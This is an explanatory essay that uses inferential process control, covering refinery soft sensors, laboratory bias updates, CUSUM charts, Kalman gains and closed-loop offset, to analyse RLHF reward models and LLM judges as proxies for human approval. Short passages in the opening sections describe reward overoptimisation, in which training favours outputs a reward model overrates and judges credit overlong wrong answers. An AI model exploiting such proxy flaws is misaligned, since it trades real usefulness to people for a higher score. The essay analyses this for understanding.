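# Steering AI by proxy signals when the true target is rarely measured: lessons from inferential process control

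## Steering by an estimate: soft sensors, reward models and the rare measurement that checks them

Chemical engineers use inferential control to regulate a quantity they cannot measure fast enough to control directly. A model estimates the quantity from cheap, fast instruments, a controller acts on the estimate, and someone occasionally checks the estimate against a slow, expensive measurement. Companies that train AI language models have a similar problem. They want outputs that people would approve of after careful reading, but careful reading is slow and expensive, so a second model scores the outputs during training and people look at a small share of them.

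The textbook plant example is the distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of trays, liquid runs down over them, and the lighter components end up at the top. The operator wants to know the product's composition, such as how much propane remains in a stream of butane, but measuring it usually requires sending a sample to a laboratory. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rate as one sample per eight-hour shift or one per day, though *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) mentions intervals of half an hour. At one sample a shift, an upset that begins just after sampling can spoil almost eight hours of product before the laboratory detects it.

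Thermometers on the trays give a reading every few seconds. At a given pressure, a mixture's boiling temperature depends on its composition, so the readings carry information about that composition. In *Control of Kaibel Distillation Column by Estimated Compositions From Temperature Measurements*, Ghadrdan, Halvorsen and colleagues describe temperature readings as robust, fast and cheap, and direct composition measurements as expensive, delayed and not especially reliable.

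### Soft sensors and inferential control

A soft sensor is a model that estimates an unmeasured quality from readings the plant already has. Engineers also call it an inferential. Torgashov and Skogestad (2019), in *The use of first principles model for evaluation of adaptive soft sensor*, built one for a pair of refinery columns, to estimate the percentage of propane and propylene in a butane product. It took three pressures and three temperatures and added them up with weights:

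estimate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

They fitted a first version to 70 samples, then compared four ways of refitting the weights as new laboratory results arrived. On test data, the best of these had a root-mean-square error of 0.45 percentage points against the laboratory values, and the worst had an error of 0.62.

The estimate is a proxy, a cheap signal that is always available to stand in for the target, the quantity one cares about. Here the target is the composition. The laboratory analysis is a reference measurement, an infrequent and expensive measurement of the target itself. In inferential control, an automatic controller adjusts the column according to the soft sensor.

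An older practice was to pick one tray and hold its temperature constant. According to Joseph (1999), in *A Tutorial on Inferential Control and its Applications*, this works well only if outside disturbances and the operator's own adjustments affect temperature and composition in a similar way. Often they don't. Weber and Brosilow (1972), in *The use of secondary measurements to improve control*, proposed estimating the composition from several measurements at once, chosen so that modelling errors and instrument noise would have little effect on the estimate. On a simulated column, an estimator using temperatures, steam flow and reflux (condensed product returned to the column) controlled composition about as well as instantaneous composition measurements did, and far better than holding any single tray at a constant temperature.

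Babu Joseph and Coleman Brosilow turned the idea into a general design method in 1978, in a series called *Inferential control of processes*. They wrote Part I, on steady-state design, and Part III, on estimators that account for how a process changes over time. In Part II, Brosilow and Tong (1978) put the Part I estimator in a control loop, also simulated, that matched or beat a tuned controller that measured composition directly. Soft sensors are now common in plants, but there is still little published evidence from live use. Lawrence and colleagues sorted 534 publications by type of evidence and found that 13 reported industrial use, though they add that plants may not report everything they run.

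### Reward models and LLM judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training a language model on a proxy for human approval. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts optimal control among the fields RLHF grew out of, which partly explains its resemblance to process control.

The labelling usually falls to a professional workforce. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, because comparing answers is much easier than writing a perfect one. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual statistical model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

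probability that a person prefers A = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives about a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no predicted preference. Comparison data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

The model in training, known as the policy, now writes answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. What the algorithm maximises is

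average r − τ × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the model it started from, and τ sets the price of moving.

The next human check comes with the next batch of labels. Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and says a smaller contract costs roughly $500,000. Developers prefer labels on fresh outputs from the current family of models ("on-policy" samples) because outputs differ from model to model. AI labels have replaced some of the human ones, but Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance for the latest models.

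An LLM judge is an ordinary language model that scores answers in place of a purpose-built reward model. Developers give it the question, the answer and grading instructions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set-up in which the judge works through a list of weighted criteria and returns true or false for each. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets the criteria worth 5 and 2 but misses the one worth 3 gets 0.7.

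Human checks on such judges can be small. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used LLM judges to score open-ended tasks in both training and evaluation. Its analysis of the judges' reliability covered 100 random instances per task and included a comparison with human ratings.

### One notation for both

Let y be the target and x the cheap readings. The estimate is

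f(x) + b,

where f is a fitted model and b is a constant correction. Every so often a reference measurement m arrives, with an error e of its own: m = y + e. In the plant, x is a set of temperatures, pressures and flows, and m comes from the laboratory. Usual practice there is to revise b when laboratory results come in and leave f alone.

For a language model, x is the text of the prompt and answer, f is the reward model or judge, and y is the approval a careful, informed reader would give. An expert's grade is a measurement m. A preference label is less informative because it is a noisy report of which of two answers has the higher y, not of how high either one is.

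### Four kinds of error

Take an invented column whose product contains 2.0% propane when a certain tray is at 60 °C, and 0.4 points less for each degree above that. An estimate can go wrong in these ways:

- Random noise: the estimate flickers between 1.8 and 2.2 while the product stays at 2.0. In the same way, a judge may pass an answer on one call and fail it on the next.
- Constant bias: the estimate is 0.3 points low at every temperature, or a judge gives every answer half a mark too much.
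- Wrong slope: the estimate falls by 0.2 points per degree, so it is right at 60 °C and worse with every degree away from it. A judge with this fault might give more credit for length than readers do.
- Failure outside the range of the fitting data: engineers fitted the line between 58 and 62 °C, and at 70 °C it gives −2% propane. The AI counterpart is a reward model's score for a style of answer that no annotator ever compared.

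Averaging a judge's verdicts reduces noise but not consistent bias. Zhang and colleagues measure noise by giving a judge the same answer and criterion five times and counting how often its verdicts agree, but a judge that is too generous every time would pass that test. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, cites studies that found both problems in LLM judges, whose verdicts were inconsistent across repeated assessments and sensitive to an answer's length and position.

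Estimated slopes are most likely to be wrong when an input varies little in the data. Operators seldom change some settings, such as a column's top pressure, so past records contain little evidence of what a change would do. In the refinery case, ordinary regression made two of the three pressure weights positive, although the physics of distillation requires them to be negative. Torgashov and Skogestad also note that their fitting data did not cover the full range of plant loads.

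A single reference measurement cannot separate these errors. If the laboratory measures 0.3 points more propane than the estimate, any of the four could be the cause, and so could a laboratory error. The errors also change over time, because fouled heat exchangers and different feeds alter the relation between x and y. Engineers call this change drift.

### Reporting a level and driving actions

How much an error matters depends on how the estimate is used. Suppose the soft sensor reads 0.3 points low. If it only feeds a display, the operator sees 1.7 when the product is at 2.0, and the product is unaffected. If it feeds a controller set to hold 2.0, the controller adjusts the column until the estimate reads 2.0. The product is then at 2.3, but the display shows it on target. This is a closed loop, because the estimate drives actions that change the thing being estimated. The lasting gap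 of 0.3 is called the offset.

Joseph shows the effect in a simulated process that pulls resin-soaked fibres through a heated die. A disturbance unlike those the estimator was designed for left a lasting offset in how far the resin had cured. A single measurement of the cure, 1,000 seconds into the run, removed almost all of this offset.

Plants move a soft sensor from reporting estimates to controlling a process only after it passes tests. In the procedure that Lawrence and colleagues describe, engineers test the sensor on held-back data, then run it live beside the laboratory results for a while. They put it in a control loop only if it keeps giving reasonable values.

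In AI, the same grader often supplies the training reward and measures the results. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same version of GPT-4o, with the same grading template, supplied the training reward and measured accuracy on a set of factual questions. The paper warns that a weaker judge may accept overlong wrong answers and so steer training in the wrong direction.

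How well a judge scores fixed examples can be a poor guide to how well it works as a training signal. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small judges to imitate a larger one, some with step-by-step reasoning before scoring and some without. On 738 fixed examples, the two groups differed only modestly in how well they agreed with the larger judge, yet the larger judge gave very different scores to the policies they were used to train. A full training run required more than a million scores, on outputs that kept changing as training progressed.

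Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction when they switched their stronger training judge from true-or-false verdicts to ratings from 0 to 10. The judge's accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons. They attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. The algorithm learns from differences between scores, so if eight answers to a prompt all get the same score, it learns nothing from them, however accurate that score is. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and other language models supplied both the "correct" verdicts and the final marks, so the result is at best suggestive about human approval.

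### Holding a setpoint and maximising a score

A plant controller usually has a setpoint s, a value to hold. It adjusts conditions until f(x) + b = s, so a change in b changes how the whole column runs. Training looks for the outputs with the largest f(x) + b, and adding a constant b does not change which outputs those are, with or without the KL penalty. A correction that is larger for long answers than for short ones does change the ranking, so it belongs with the errors of slope.

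The two aims also differ in whether they have a stopping point. A controller that has reached its setpoint does not need to move further, and the setpoint normally lies in a range that engineers know well. A maximiser has no setpoint and selects whatever f scores highest. Among a large number of outputs, the top scorers will tend to be those that f overrates. If maximisation goes far enough, it can become overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the target stalls or falls.

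The distinction between plants and training is not perfectly sharp. A reward can encode a setpoint, for instance as minus the squared distance from s, and then b matters again. Plants also maximise, as in Joseph's fibre process, where a lower control layer holds the cure at its setpoint while a higher layer raises the pulling speed as far as the temperature and pressure limits allow.

RLHF usually restrains the policy with a KL penalty, which keeps its outputs close to the kind that people have compared. Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out because it didn't improve results in their tests, so only the length of the run and a cap on each update limited how far their policies could move.

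## A refinery debutaniser: correcting an estimate with a few laboratory samples

The simplest way to correct a soft sensor is to change b, the constant in f(x) + b, whenever a laboratory result arrives. If the result is half a degree above the estimate, the software adds half a degree to every estimate until the next result. Engineers call this a bias update, and it is very common. Quelhas and Pinto showed in *Soft sensor models* that it can make the estimates worse.

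Quelhas and Pinto's example is a debutaniser, a distillation column that separates liquefied petroleum gas (mostly propane and butane) from petrol. Molecules with more than four carbon atoms belong in the petrol, so the refinery wants few of them in the gas. Staff check this only a few times a day, using a weathering test that gives a temperature, which rises with the share of heavier molecules. Between tests, a soft sensor with three inputs estimates the weathering temperature and passes the estimate to the column's automatic controller. The sensor came from industrial practice, but Quelhas and Pinto tested it on a simulated column, where they knew the true weathering temperature at every moment.

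### What a full correction does

Let d = y − f(x) be the model's error before any correction, with long-run mean μ and variance s². A laboratory sample at time i reveals dᵢ, if the laboratory makes no errors of its own. Suppose the software adds a fraction φ of dᵢ to the estimates that follow. At a later time n, the remaining error is

dₙ − φdᵢ.

Its mean is (1 − φ)μ, so a full correction (φ = 1) brings the average error to zero. For the variance, Quelhas and Pinto leave out every covariance between errors at different times, which amounts to assuming that those errors are independent. The variances of independent quantities add, so the remaining error has variance

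s² + φ²s² = (1 + φ²)s².

A full correction raises the variance from s² to 2s², so a sensor whose errors had a standard deviation of 1 °C now has one of 1.41 °C. This happens because dᵢ includes the model's chance error at the moment of sampling, and the correction carries that error into every estimate until the next sample.

The mean squared error, which is the squared mean plus the variance, is one way to compare the gain with the loss. It is μ² + s² without correction and 2s² with full correction, so a full update reduces it only if the lasting error μ is larger than s, the typical size of the random error.

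Quelhas and Pinto propose φ = ½ as a compromise. They rescale the mean error and the variance so that each runs from 0 to 1, then minimise their sum, (1 − φ) + φ². Because of the rescaling, the answer is ½ for every plant, whether the lasting error is a tenth of a degree or ten degrees. Minimising the mean squared error instead gives φ = μ²/(μ² + s²), which is 0.9 when μ is three times s and 0.01 when μ is a tenth of s. Quelhas and Pinto acknowledge that the right objective depends on the plant's needs, and ½ is best read as an illustration.

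Their simulation also has independent errors. For each moment they drew new operating conditions at random and one of three feeds: the nominal feed, one with a boiling curve 5% steeper, or one with a curve 5% flatter. No instrument measured the feed composition. Suppose, to simplify, that an off-nominal feed moves the model's error up or down by Δ. Without correction the error is −Δ, 0 or Δ, each a third of the time, and its variance is 2Δ²/3. With full correction, a sample from one feed sets the constant for estimates made on another. The error can then reach 2Δ in either direction, and its variance doubles to 4Δ²/3. Quelhas and Pinto's plots show the same pattern for a model that is perfect on the nominal feed, with three humps in the error distribution before correction and five after.

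A feed that changes at random from one moment to the next is about the worst case for a bias update, because the error has gone by the time the correction is applied. But real refineries often run the same crude oil for days.

### Errors that last until the next sample

Suppose that errors k steps apart have correlation ρ. The variance of dₙ − φdᵢ, for a sample taken k steps earlier, is then

s²(1 + φ² − 2φρ) = s²[(φ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ²].

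The squared term is zero when φ = ρ, so the best weight equals the correlation. A full update has variance 2s²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than s² only if ρ exceeds ½.

If ρ = 0.8, a full update cuts the variance from s² to 0.4s², and the best weight cuts it to 0.36s². If ρ = 0.2, a full update raises the variance from s² to 1.6s², and the best weight cuts it only to 0.96s². When a plant's errors are short-lived, this kind of correction therefore helps little at best, and a full update can make the estimate much worse.

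The correlation also falls as the sample ages. If it falls by 5% an hour, it is still 0.66 after eight hours, and full correction helps. After about thirteen and a half hours it drops below ½, so a plant that samples once a day would have smaller random errors if it then stopped applying the correction until the next sample.

Results from a working plant fall between these cases. *Froth Pipeline Water Content Estimation and Control*, by Miao, Xu and colleagues, describes soft sensors at Syncrude, a Canadian oil sands company, that estimate the water content of bitumen froth in two parallel lines. A laboratory result arrives roughly every hour and a half and is already about an hour old. The update works like a proportional-integral controller and adjusts b using both the latest difference and the accumulated differences.

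On the first line, the update reduced the error figure from 3.955 to 1.416, and on the second from 1.463 to 1.340. The paper labels these figures root-mean-square errors, but three of the four equal the squares of the standard deviations printed beside them, so they are almost certainly mean squares. If so, the first line had a lasting error of about 1.6 percentage points of water, which the update removed while raising the variance of the errors by only 4%. The second line had almost no lasting error, and the update cut the variance by about 8%. The variance came nowhere near doubling on either line, which suggests that the errors lasted long enough for hourly samples to detect them.

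### Correcting by a fraction each time

Most plants protect themselves from a bad laboratory result by accepting only part of each correction:

new b = old b + K × (laboratory result − estimate at the time of sampling).

K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1. *Process Control* (King, 2016), a handbook by a consultant to the oil and chemical industries, gives its usual value as about 0.3, and King's *Practical Process Control Part 22* gives about 0.35. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab*, a manual page for a soft-sensor product, calls the gain a "belief factor" and gives a higher default of 0.5.

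With K = 0.35, a lasting error shrinks to 65% of its original size after one sample, 42% after two and 8% after six. King calculates that with daily samples and K = 0.3, the correction lags the error by about 67 hours.

King still considers the practice flawed. King reports that when engineers look for the K that would have minimised the squared errors on past data, they usually get zero, and that updating makes the sensor less accurate "in almost every case". This is a practitioner's judgement, without published data to support it. The test also favours zero if it uses the records the model was fitted to, because regression makes the average error on those records zero. But the mechanism is real, and its effect is easy to calculate.

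Assume that the model has no lasting error, and that the differences between laboratory and model are independent with variance s². Each new b is then (1 − K) times the old b plus K times the newest difference. In the long run the variance v of b settles where

v = (1 − K)²v + K²s², which gives v = Ks²/(2 − K).

The next difference is independent of b, so the variance after correction is

s² + v = 2s²/(2 − K).

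At K = 0.35 this is 1.21s², so running the filter when there is nothing to correct raises the standard deviation by 10%.

King's own factor is 1 + K², or 1.12 at K = 0.35. It includes noise from the latest sample only, but older samples also leave noise in b. The previous sample contributes K²(1 − K)² and the one before that K²(1 − K)⁴. Including the latest sample's K², the contributions sum to K/(2 − K). King's factor is therefore right for the first update but too low for a filter that has been running for a while. At K = 1 each result replaces the last one, and both formulas give the factor of 2 that Quelhas and Pinto found.

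### When a gain of 0.35 is right

The filter adds noise, but it helps when the lasting error changes over time, for example as a catalyst loses activity. Kalman filtering, the standard theory of updating an estimate from noisy measurements, shows how much the error must vary to justify a given gain.

Let the lasting error β take a random step between samples, with variance Q. Each laboratory comparison shows β plus noise of variance R, where the noise includes laboratory error and any model error that is gone by the next sample. Let P be the variance of the uncertainty about β just before a comparison. The best gain weighs that uncertainty against the noise:

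K = P/(P + R).

The comparison reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)P, and the next random step adds Q. In a steady state the two effects balance, so P = (1 − K)P + Q, and therefore P = Q/K. Rearranging the formula for K gives P = KR/(1 − K). Equating the two expressions for P yields

Q/R = K²/(1 − K).

For K = 0.35, the ratio is 0.19. In terms of standard deviations, the customary gain is best if the lasting error typically moves between samples by about 43% of the noise. A best gain of zero, which King says is the usual finding, means the lasting error hardly moves.

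| Gain K | Variance with no lasting error, relative to s² | King's one-sample factor | Samples needed to remove 90% of a lasting error | Drift-to-noise ratio Q/R at which K is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 22 | 0.01 |
| 0.35 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 6 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | no finite value |

The best gain depends on how often the plant takes samples and how precise its laboratory is. Suppose the best gain is 0.35 for a plant that takes three samples a day. If it cuts back to one a day, the error wanders for three times as long between samples, so Q triples and the best gain rises to 0.52. If it still takes three samples a day but the standard deviation of the laboratory noise triples, R increases ninefold and the best gain falls to 0.13.

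In *Adaptación automática de sensores inferenciales. Un enfoque bayesiano*, Sangoi, Sanseverinatti and colleagues found this dependence in a simulated synthetic-rubber plant with a laboratory sample every four hours. They tried every gain from 0 to 1 under six conditions. In three of them, including the undisturbed plant, any gain above 0.2 did about equally well. The choice mattered much more when the laboratory's error tripled, when a flow meter stuck at its last reading for 20 hours, and when several faults struck together. Their alternative recalculates the weight of each laboratory result from the mean and spread of recent errors, and its performance came close to that of the best fixed gain in every condition. Rockwell Automation suggests a simpler method, fitting the gain to past data by minimising the squared error of the corrected estimate at the next laboratory sample. The next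 sample is needed because scoring a correction on the sample that produced it would always favour K = 1.

### Separating a lasting error from noise

Correcting after every sample treats each difference between the laboratory result and the estimate as partly lasting and partly noise, regardless of earlier differences. Friedman (2008), in *To b(ias) or not to b(ias)?*, rejects both "never" and "every day" as answers to how often a plant should correct. A third option is to correct only when the differences show a lasting error. King recommends detecting such an error with a CUSUM, a running total of the differences. Random differences largely cancel, so the total stays roughly level. A lasting error adds the same amount at each sample, so the total rises or falls steadily, and its slope is the size of the error.

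The table below lists twelve invented differences, in °C, between laboratory measurements and estimates of weathering temperature. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.4 °C, and a lasting error of 0.6 °C begins at sample 7. The last two columns show an alarm total, explained below, and the correction a filter with K = 0.35 would have reached.

| Sample | Laboratory minus uncorrected estimate | Running total | Alarm total | Filter's correction |
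|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.50 |

The running total shows the change much more clearly than the individual differences, none of which is enough to identify it. The 0.6 at sample 5 is pure noise, yet it is bigger than three of the six differences after the change. The total is 0.1 after the first six samples, almost where it started, then climbs by 3.6 over the next six, a slope of 0.6 per sample. A straight line fitted to the totals from sample 6 to sample 12 has the same slope. JMP's *Interpret a Two-Sided CUSUM Chart*, a manual page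 for statistical software, notes that the point where the slope changes shows when the shift happened, which helps engineers look for its cause.

The average of six differences has a standard error of 0.4/√6, or 0.16 °C, so a slope of 0.6 is well clear of zero. Someone who picks the starting point after looking at the chart will overstate that confidence, though, because random totals also have stretches that look like slopes. A rule fixed in advance avoids this. JMP's *Statistical Details for V-Mask CUSUM Control Charts* gives a one-sided version:

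new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + difference − k).

Here k is half the shift that operators want to detect, and an alarm sounds when the total passes a limit h. JMP expresses differences in units of standard error, but the arithmetic also works in degrees. With k = 0.3 °C and h = 1.6 °C, the alarm total in the table stays near zero until the change and passes the limit at sample 11. The same rule with the signs reversed detects errors in the other direction.

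After an alarm, the engineer adds the slope to b. The earlier differences were calculated with the old b, so King advises either resetting the total to zero or recalculating those differences with the new b.

King argues that waiting for six samples does little harm, because a filter with K = 0.35 would have made only 92% of the correction by then. This comparison favours the CUSUM because it ignores how much the filter corrects before the sixth sample. The filter starts correcting at once and, in the table, reaches 0.57 °C by sample 9, two samples before the alarm. If a lasting error appears just before a sample, the errors the filter leaves after that sample add up to the equivalent of the full error for 1.9 sampling intervals. A plant that waits for six results runs with the full error for five intervals. The CUSUM does avoid needless corrections. Between samples 1 and 6, when there was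 no lasting error, the filter moved the estimate up and down by as much as 0.14 °C, while a plant using the CUSUM would have left it unchanged.

Some plants automate the method by recomputing the slope from the last few samples and correcting every time. With two differences, the rule adds their average to b. With three, it adds a weighted average, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In the rubber-plant simulation, Sangoi and colleagues found that both versions did worse than the ordinary filter. One likely reason is that the rule counts the same error twice. If a lasting error of 1 °C appears, the two-sample rule first adds 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. At the next sample the remaining difference is 0.5, and the rule adds the average of 0.5 and 1, bringing the total correction to 1.25. Recalculating the old difference after each correction would prevent this overshoot, but the rule as Sangoi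 and colleagues write it doesn't do this. King, too, prefers to correct only when the slope passes a threshold.

Maloney's *Automatic inferential bias adjustment* (2017) studied a threshold of this kind at an alumina refinery that already corrected its estimates by CUSUM with a fixed trigger. In simulation, a trigger that varied with the process's standard deviation gave smaller average errors on all five of the refinery's digestion units. But the trigger settings that gave the smallest average error no longer met the definition of a CUSUM, so the study doesn't settle how long a plant should wait.

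### Checking the sensor over months

A CUSUM finds lasting errors but says little about whether the sensor follows real changes in the product. For that, King, in *Practical Process Control Part 21*, uses a performance index:

index = 1 − (variance of the estimation error)/(variance of the property itself).

A perfect sensor scores 1, and one that always reports the average scores 0. A negative score means that a controller acting on the estimate would do more harm than good. The more familiar R², the squared correlation between the estimates and the laboratory results, can be high even when a sensor has a serious fault. In an example from King's handbook, a sensor that reads three times the true value has an R² of 1 and an index of −3. A sensor that always reads five units too high scores 1 on both measures, so neither can replace the CUSUM.

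A successful controller also distorts the index. Suppose the sensor's errors have half the standard deviation of the property, which gives an index of 0.75. If good control then halves the property's standard deviation, the index falls to 0 even though the sensor's errors haven't changed. King avoids this by using the property's variance from before the controller went into service.

King's other long-run check counts good days, when the sensor's error is within 1.96 standard deviations. About 95% of days should be good if the sensor is performing as designed. Over a year of daily checks, King expects between 338 and 354 good days, and suggests rebuilding the sensor if there are fewer. The range comes from the binomial distribution, which treats each day as independent. When errors persist from one day to the next, bad days come in runs, so the count will fall outside that range more often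 than the calculation implies.

### Comparing the right estimate with the right sample

All these methods depend on the difference between a laboratory result and an estimate, and that difference is meaningful only if both refer to the same moment. The sample may be hours old when the result arrives, so the software has to look up the estimate from the time of sampling.

The recorded time is often wrong because, as King notes, many laboratory systems store the scheduled sampling time instead of the actual one. Suppose the weathering temperature is rising by 0.6 °C an hour, and an operator takes the ten o'clock sample at half past nine. The software compares the sample with the ten o'clock estimate, which is 0.3 °C higher, so an accurate sensor appears to read too high. Such errors average out across the hundreds of records engineers use to build a model, but a bias update may use just one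 record. Pharmaceutical plants deal with the problem by fitting the sampling point with a switch that logs the time and triggers a label printer.

Laboratory error also reduces the weight a sample should get. If the error has variance V, the best weight for a single correction falls from ρ to ρs²/(s² + V), so a laboratory variance half as large as s² reduces the weight by a third. Test standards give a repeatability r, which describes how closely one technician's repeat tests on one sample agree, and King converts it to an error variance of r²/8. A repeatability of 1 °C implies a standard deviation of 0.35 °C. Results from real plant samples can vary more than that because, as Rockwell Automation points out, different operators draw the samples, different technicians test them, and the samples can degrade on the way to the laboratory. Rockwell Automation recommends measuring the total variation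 directly, by having several operators take several samples and several technicians analyse them.

Software can also reject suspicious results. Rockwell Automation's product can ignore a result that is too high, too low, too late or too different from the last one, and it can cap b. But a real upset also produces unusual results, and if the software ignores them, the sensor will go uncorrected when it most needs correcting.

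Variable delays can make the estimate unstable as well as blur the comparison. Griesing-Scheiwe, Shardt and colleagues (2020), in *Soft Sensor Design for Restricted Variable Sampling Time*, simulated a stirred reactor in which both the laboratory's delay and the interval between samples changed over time. A conventional sensor with a bias update became unstable, but a version they modified to allow for the variation gave good estimates. Delayed feedback often causes instability. For instance, if two results arrive together and the software compares both with estimates from before the last correction, it corrects the same error twice.

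An on-stream analyser, which tests the product automatically, avoids the uncertain sampling times but responds more slowly than the soft sensor, so the two will disagree during a disturbance even if both are accurate. King solves this by passing a copy of the estimate through a matching delay and lag before comparing it with the analyser's reading. The controller keeps using the undelayed estimate.

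Küsel, Wiid and Craig (2020), in *Soft sensor design for the optimisation of parallel debutaniser columns*, wanted to estimate the five-carbon hydrocarbons in the streams leaving the top of two real debutanisers, but the laboratory sampled those streams only three times a week, at irregular times. After the two streams had merged and passed through more equipment, the laboratory tested the butane product every eight hours and an analyser tested it every 20 minutes. The analyser read so much lower than the laboratory that operators didn't trust it.

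Küsel and colleagues rescaled the analyser's readings to fit the laboratory results. They then averaged the two columns' estimates in proportion to flow, delayed and smoothed the result to imitate the vessels in between, and allowed for the propane that another column removes. Over about eleven days without any bias updates, this calculated value correlated with the rescaled analyser at 0.71, while the individual column estimates correlated with their own laboratory samples at 0.46 and 0.38. The method can't identify which column caused an error, so it divides each correction between them according to flow, even when only one column's sensor is faulty.

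King warns that an operator who sees a laboratory result may already have changed the controller's target to allow for it before the software updates b, so the same error may be corrected twice. A sudden change in b also makes the controller adjust the column abruptly, so engineers usually phase the change in. In a closed loop, any remaining error in b becomes an offset in the product.

### What a constant cannot repair

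Even a perfectly timed comparison with an exact laboratory result gives the sensor's error at only one set of operating conditions. Quelhas and Pinto use two simple plants to show when that is enough. In both, x is a measured input and z is something nobody measures, such as the quality of the feed:

- type B: y = x + z
- type A: y = (x + z)/x

Suppose engineers fit a model of the correct form to each plant while z = 2. Later z changes to 3, and a laboratory sample arrives while x = 2.

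In the type B plant, the model gives 4 and the laboratory measures 5. Adding 1 to the model's estimate makes it correct at every value of x until z changes again.

In the type A plant, the model gives 2.0 and the laboratory finds 2.5, so the update adds 0.5. The estimate is now right at x = 2. But if the plant moves to x = 8, the true value is 1.375, the uncorrected model gives 1.25, and the corrected one gives 1.75. The correction has turned an error of 0.125 into one of 0.375. If z moved from z₀ to z₁ and the sample came at x₁, the error that remains at any other x is

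(z₁ − z₀)(1/x − 1/x₁).

If x is positive, the correction helps only while x is less than twice x₁. Adding a constant can correct the model everywhere only if the true quality is the sum of a function of x and a function of z.

Rockwell Automation's software can also multiply the estimate by a correction instead of adding one, which suits errors that grow in proportion to the estimate. In the type A plant the multiplier would be 1.25, giving a corrected estimate of 1.56 at x = 8. That is closer to the true value than 1.75 but still worse than no correction.

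The simulated debutaniser had this fault to some extent. Even when Quelhas and Pinto gave it a model that was perfect on the nominal feed, the model's errors on each of the other two feeds varied with the operating conditions.

A wrong slope has the same effect. In the earlier invented column, the estimate might fall by 0.2 points of propane per degree when it should fall by 0.4. At 62 °C the true value is 1.2% and the estimate is 1.6%, so a full update subtracts 0.4 points from later estimates. When the tray cools to 58 °C, the true value is 2.8% and the corrected estimate is 2.0%, twice as far off as without the update. Likewise, if an automated grader gives too much credit for length, a constant correction chosen to suit short answers would leave long ones overrated.

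A CUSUM doesn't solve the problem either. If the plant moves back and forth between two operating points, the running total climbs at one and falls at the other, as if new lasting errors kept appearing. Plotting the differences against x instead of time would reveal the pattern, if the laboratory has sampled at enough different values of x. Correcting the error then means refitting f, which takes more samples than updating a constant.

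## A distillation column: why the most accurate estimate can be the wrong one to control

Engineers usually pick a soft sensor by how closely its estimates match laboratory results. *Consistency of property estimators in distillation column control* (Pannocchia and Brambilla, 2003) proposed a different test for sensors used for control. The paper calls an estimator consistent (not in the statistical sense) if a controller acting on it keeps the offset in the true quality small when disturbances enter the column or operators change the setpoint. In the paper's simulated column, the temperatures that gave the most precise estimates did not give the smallest offset. A bias update can correct an offset only after a laboratory result arrives.

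### How the offset arises

Let u be the controller's adjustment, such as the steam that heats the column, and let d be a disturbance that nobody measures, such as a change in the feed. Count everything as a change from normal operation. For small changes, the true quality y and a tray temperature x respond roughly in proportion:

y = g₁u + g₂d

x = h₁u + h₂d

The soft sensor's estimate is Kx, where K is the slope that engineers fitted. Most industrial controllers have integral action, which means that they keep changing u for as long as any gap remains between the estimate and the setpoint r. Once the column settles, then, Kx = r. Solving for u gives

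u = r/(Kh₁) − (h₂/h₁)d,

and substituting this into the equation for y gives the offset:

r − y = [1 − g₁/(Kh₁)]r + [g₁h₂/h₁ − g₂]d.

The slope K appears only in the first bracket. It affects how far the product moves when operators change the setpoint, but refitting it can't remove the offset that a disturbance leaves behind. With the setpoint unchanged, the estimate is on target at only one temperature, and the controller returns the tray to that temperature whatever the slope. The second bracket is zero only if h₂/h₁ = g₂/g₁, meaning that the disturbance and the adjustment affect the temperature in the same proportion as they affect the quality. Engineers can get closer to that only by choosing a different sensor.

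Pannocchia, Leoni and Brambilla (2004) generalize this result in *A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Property Estimators in Inferential Control*. If a plant has as many auxiliary readings as controlled qualities, K is a square matrix and cancels in the same way.

For a numerical example, take the invented column from earlier, whose product contains 2.0% propane when one tray, now tray A, is at 60 °C. Add a thermometer on another tray, B, and suppose that the column responds like this:

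| Change | Propane | Tray A | Tray B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of steam | −0.4 points | +1 °C | +2 °C |
| A change in the feed | +0.6 points | −0.5 °C | −2.8 °C |

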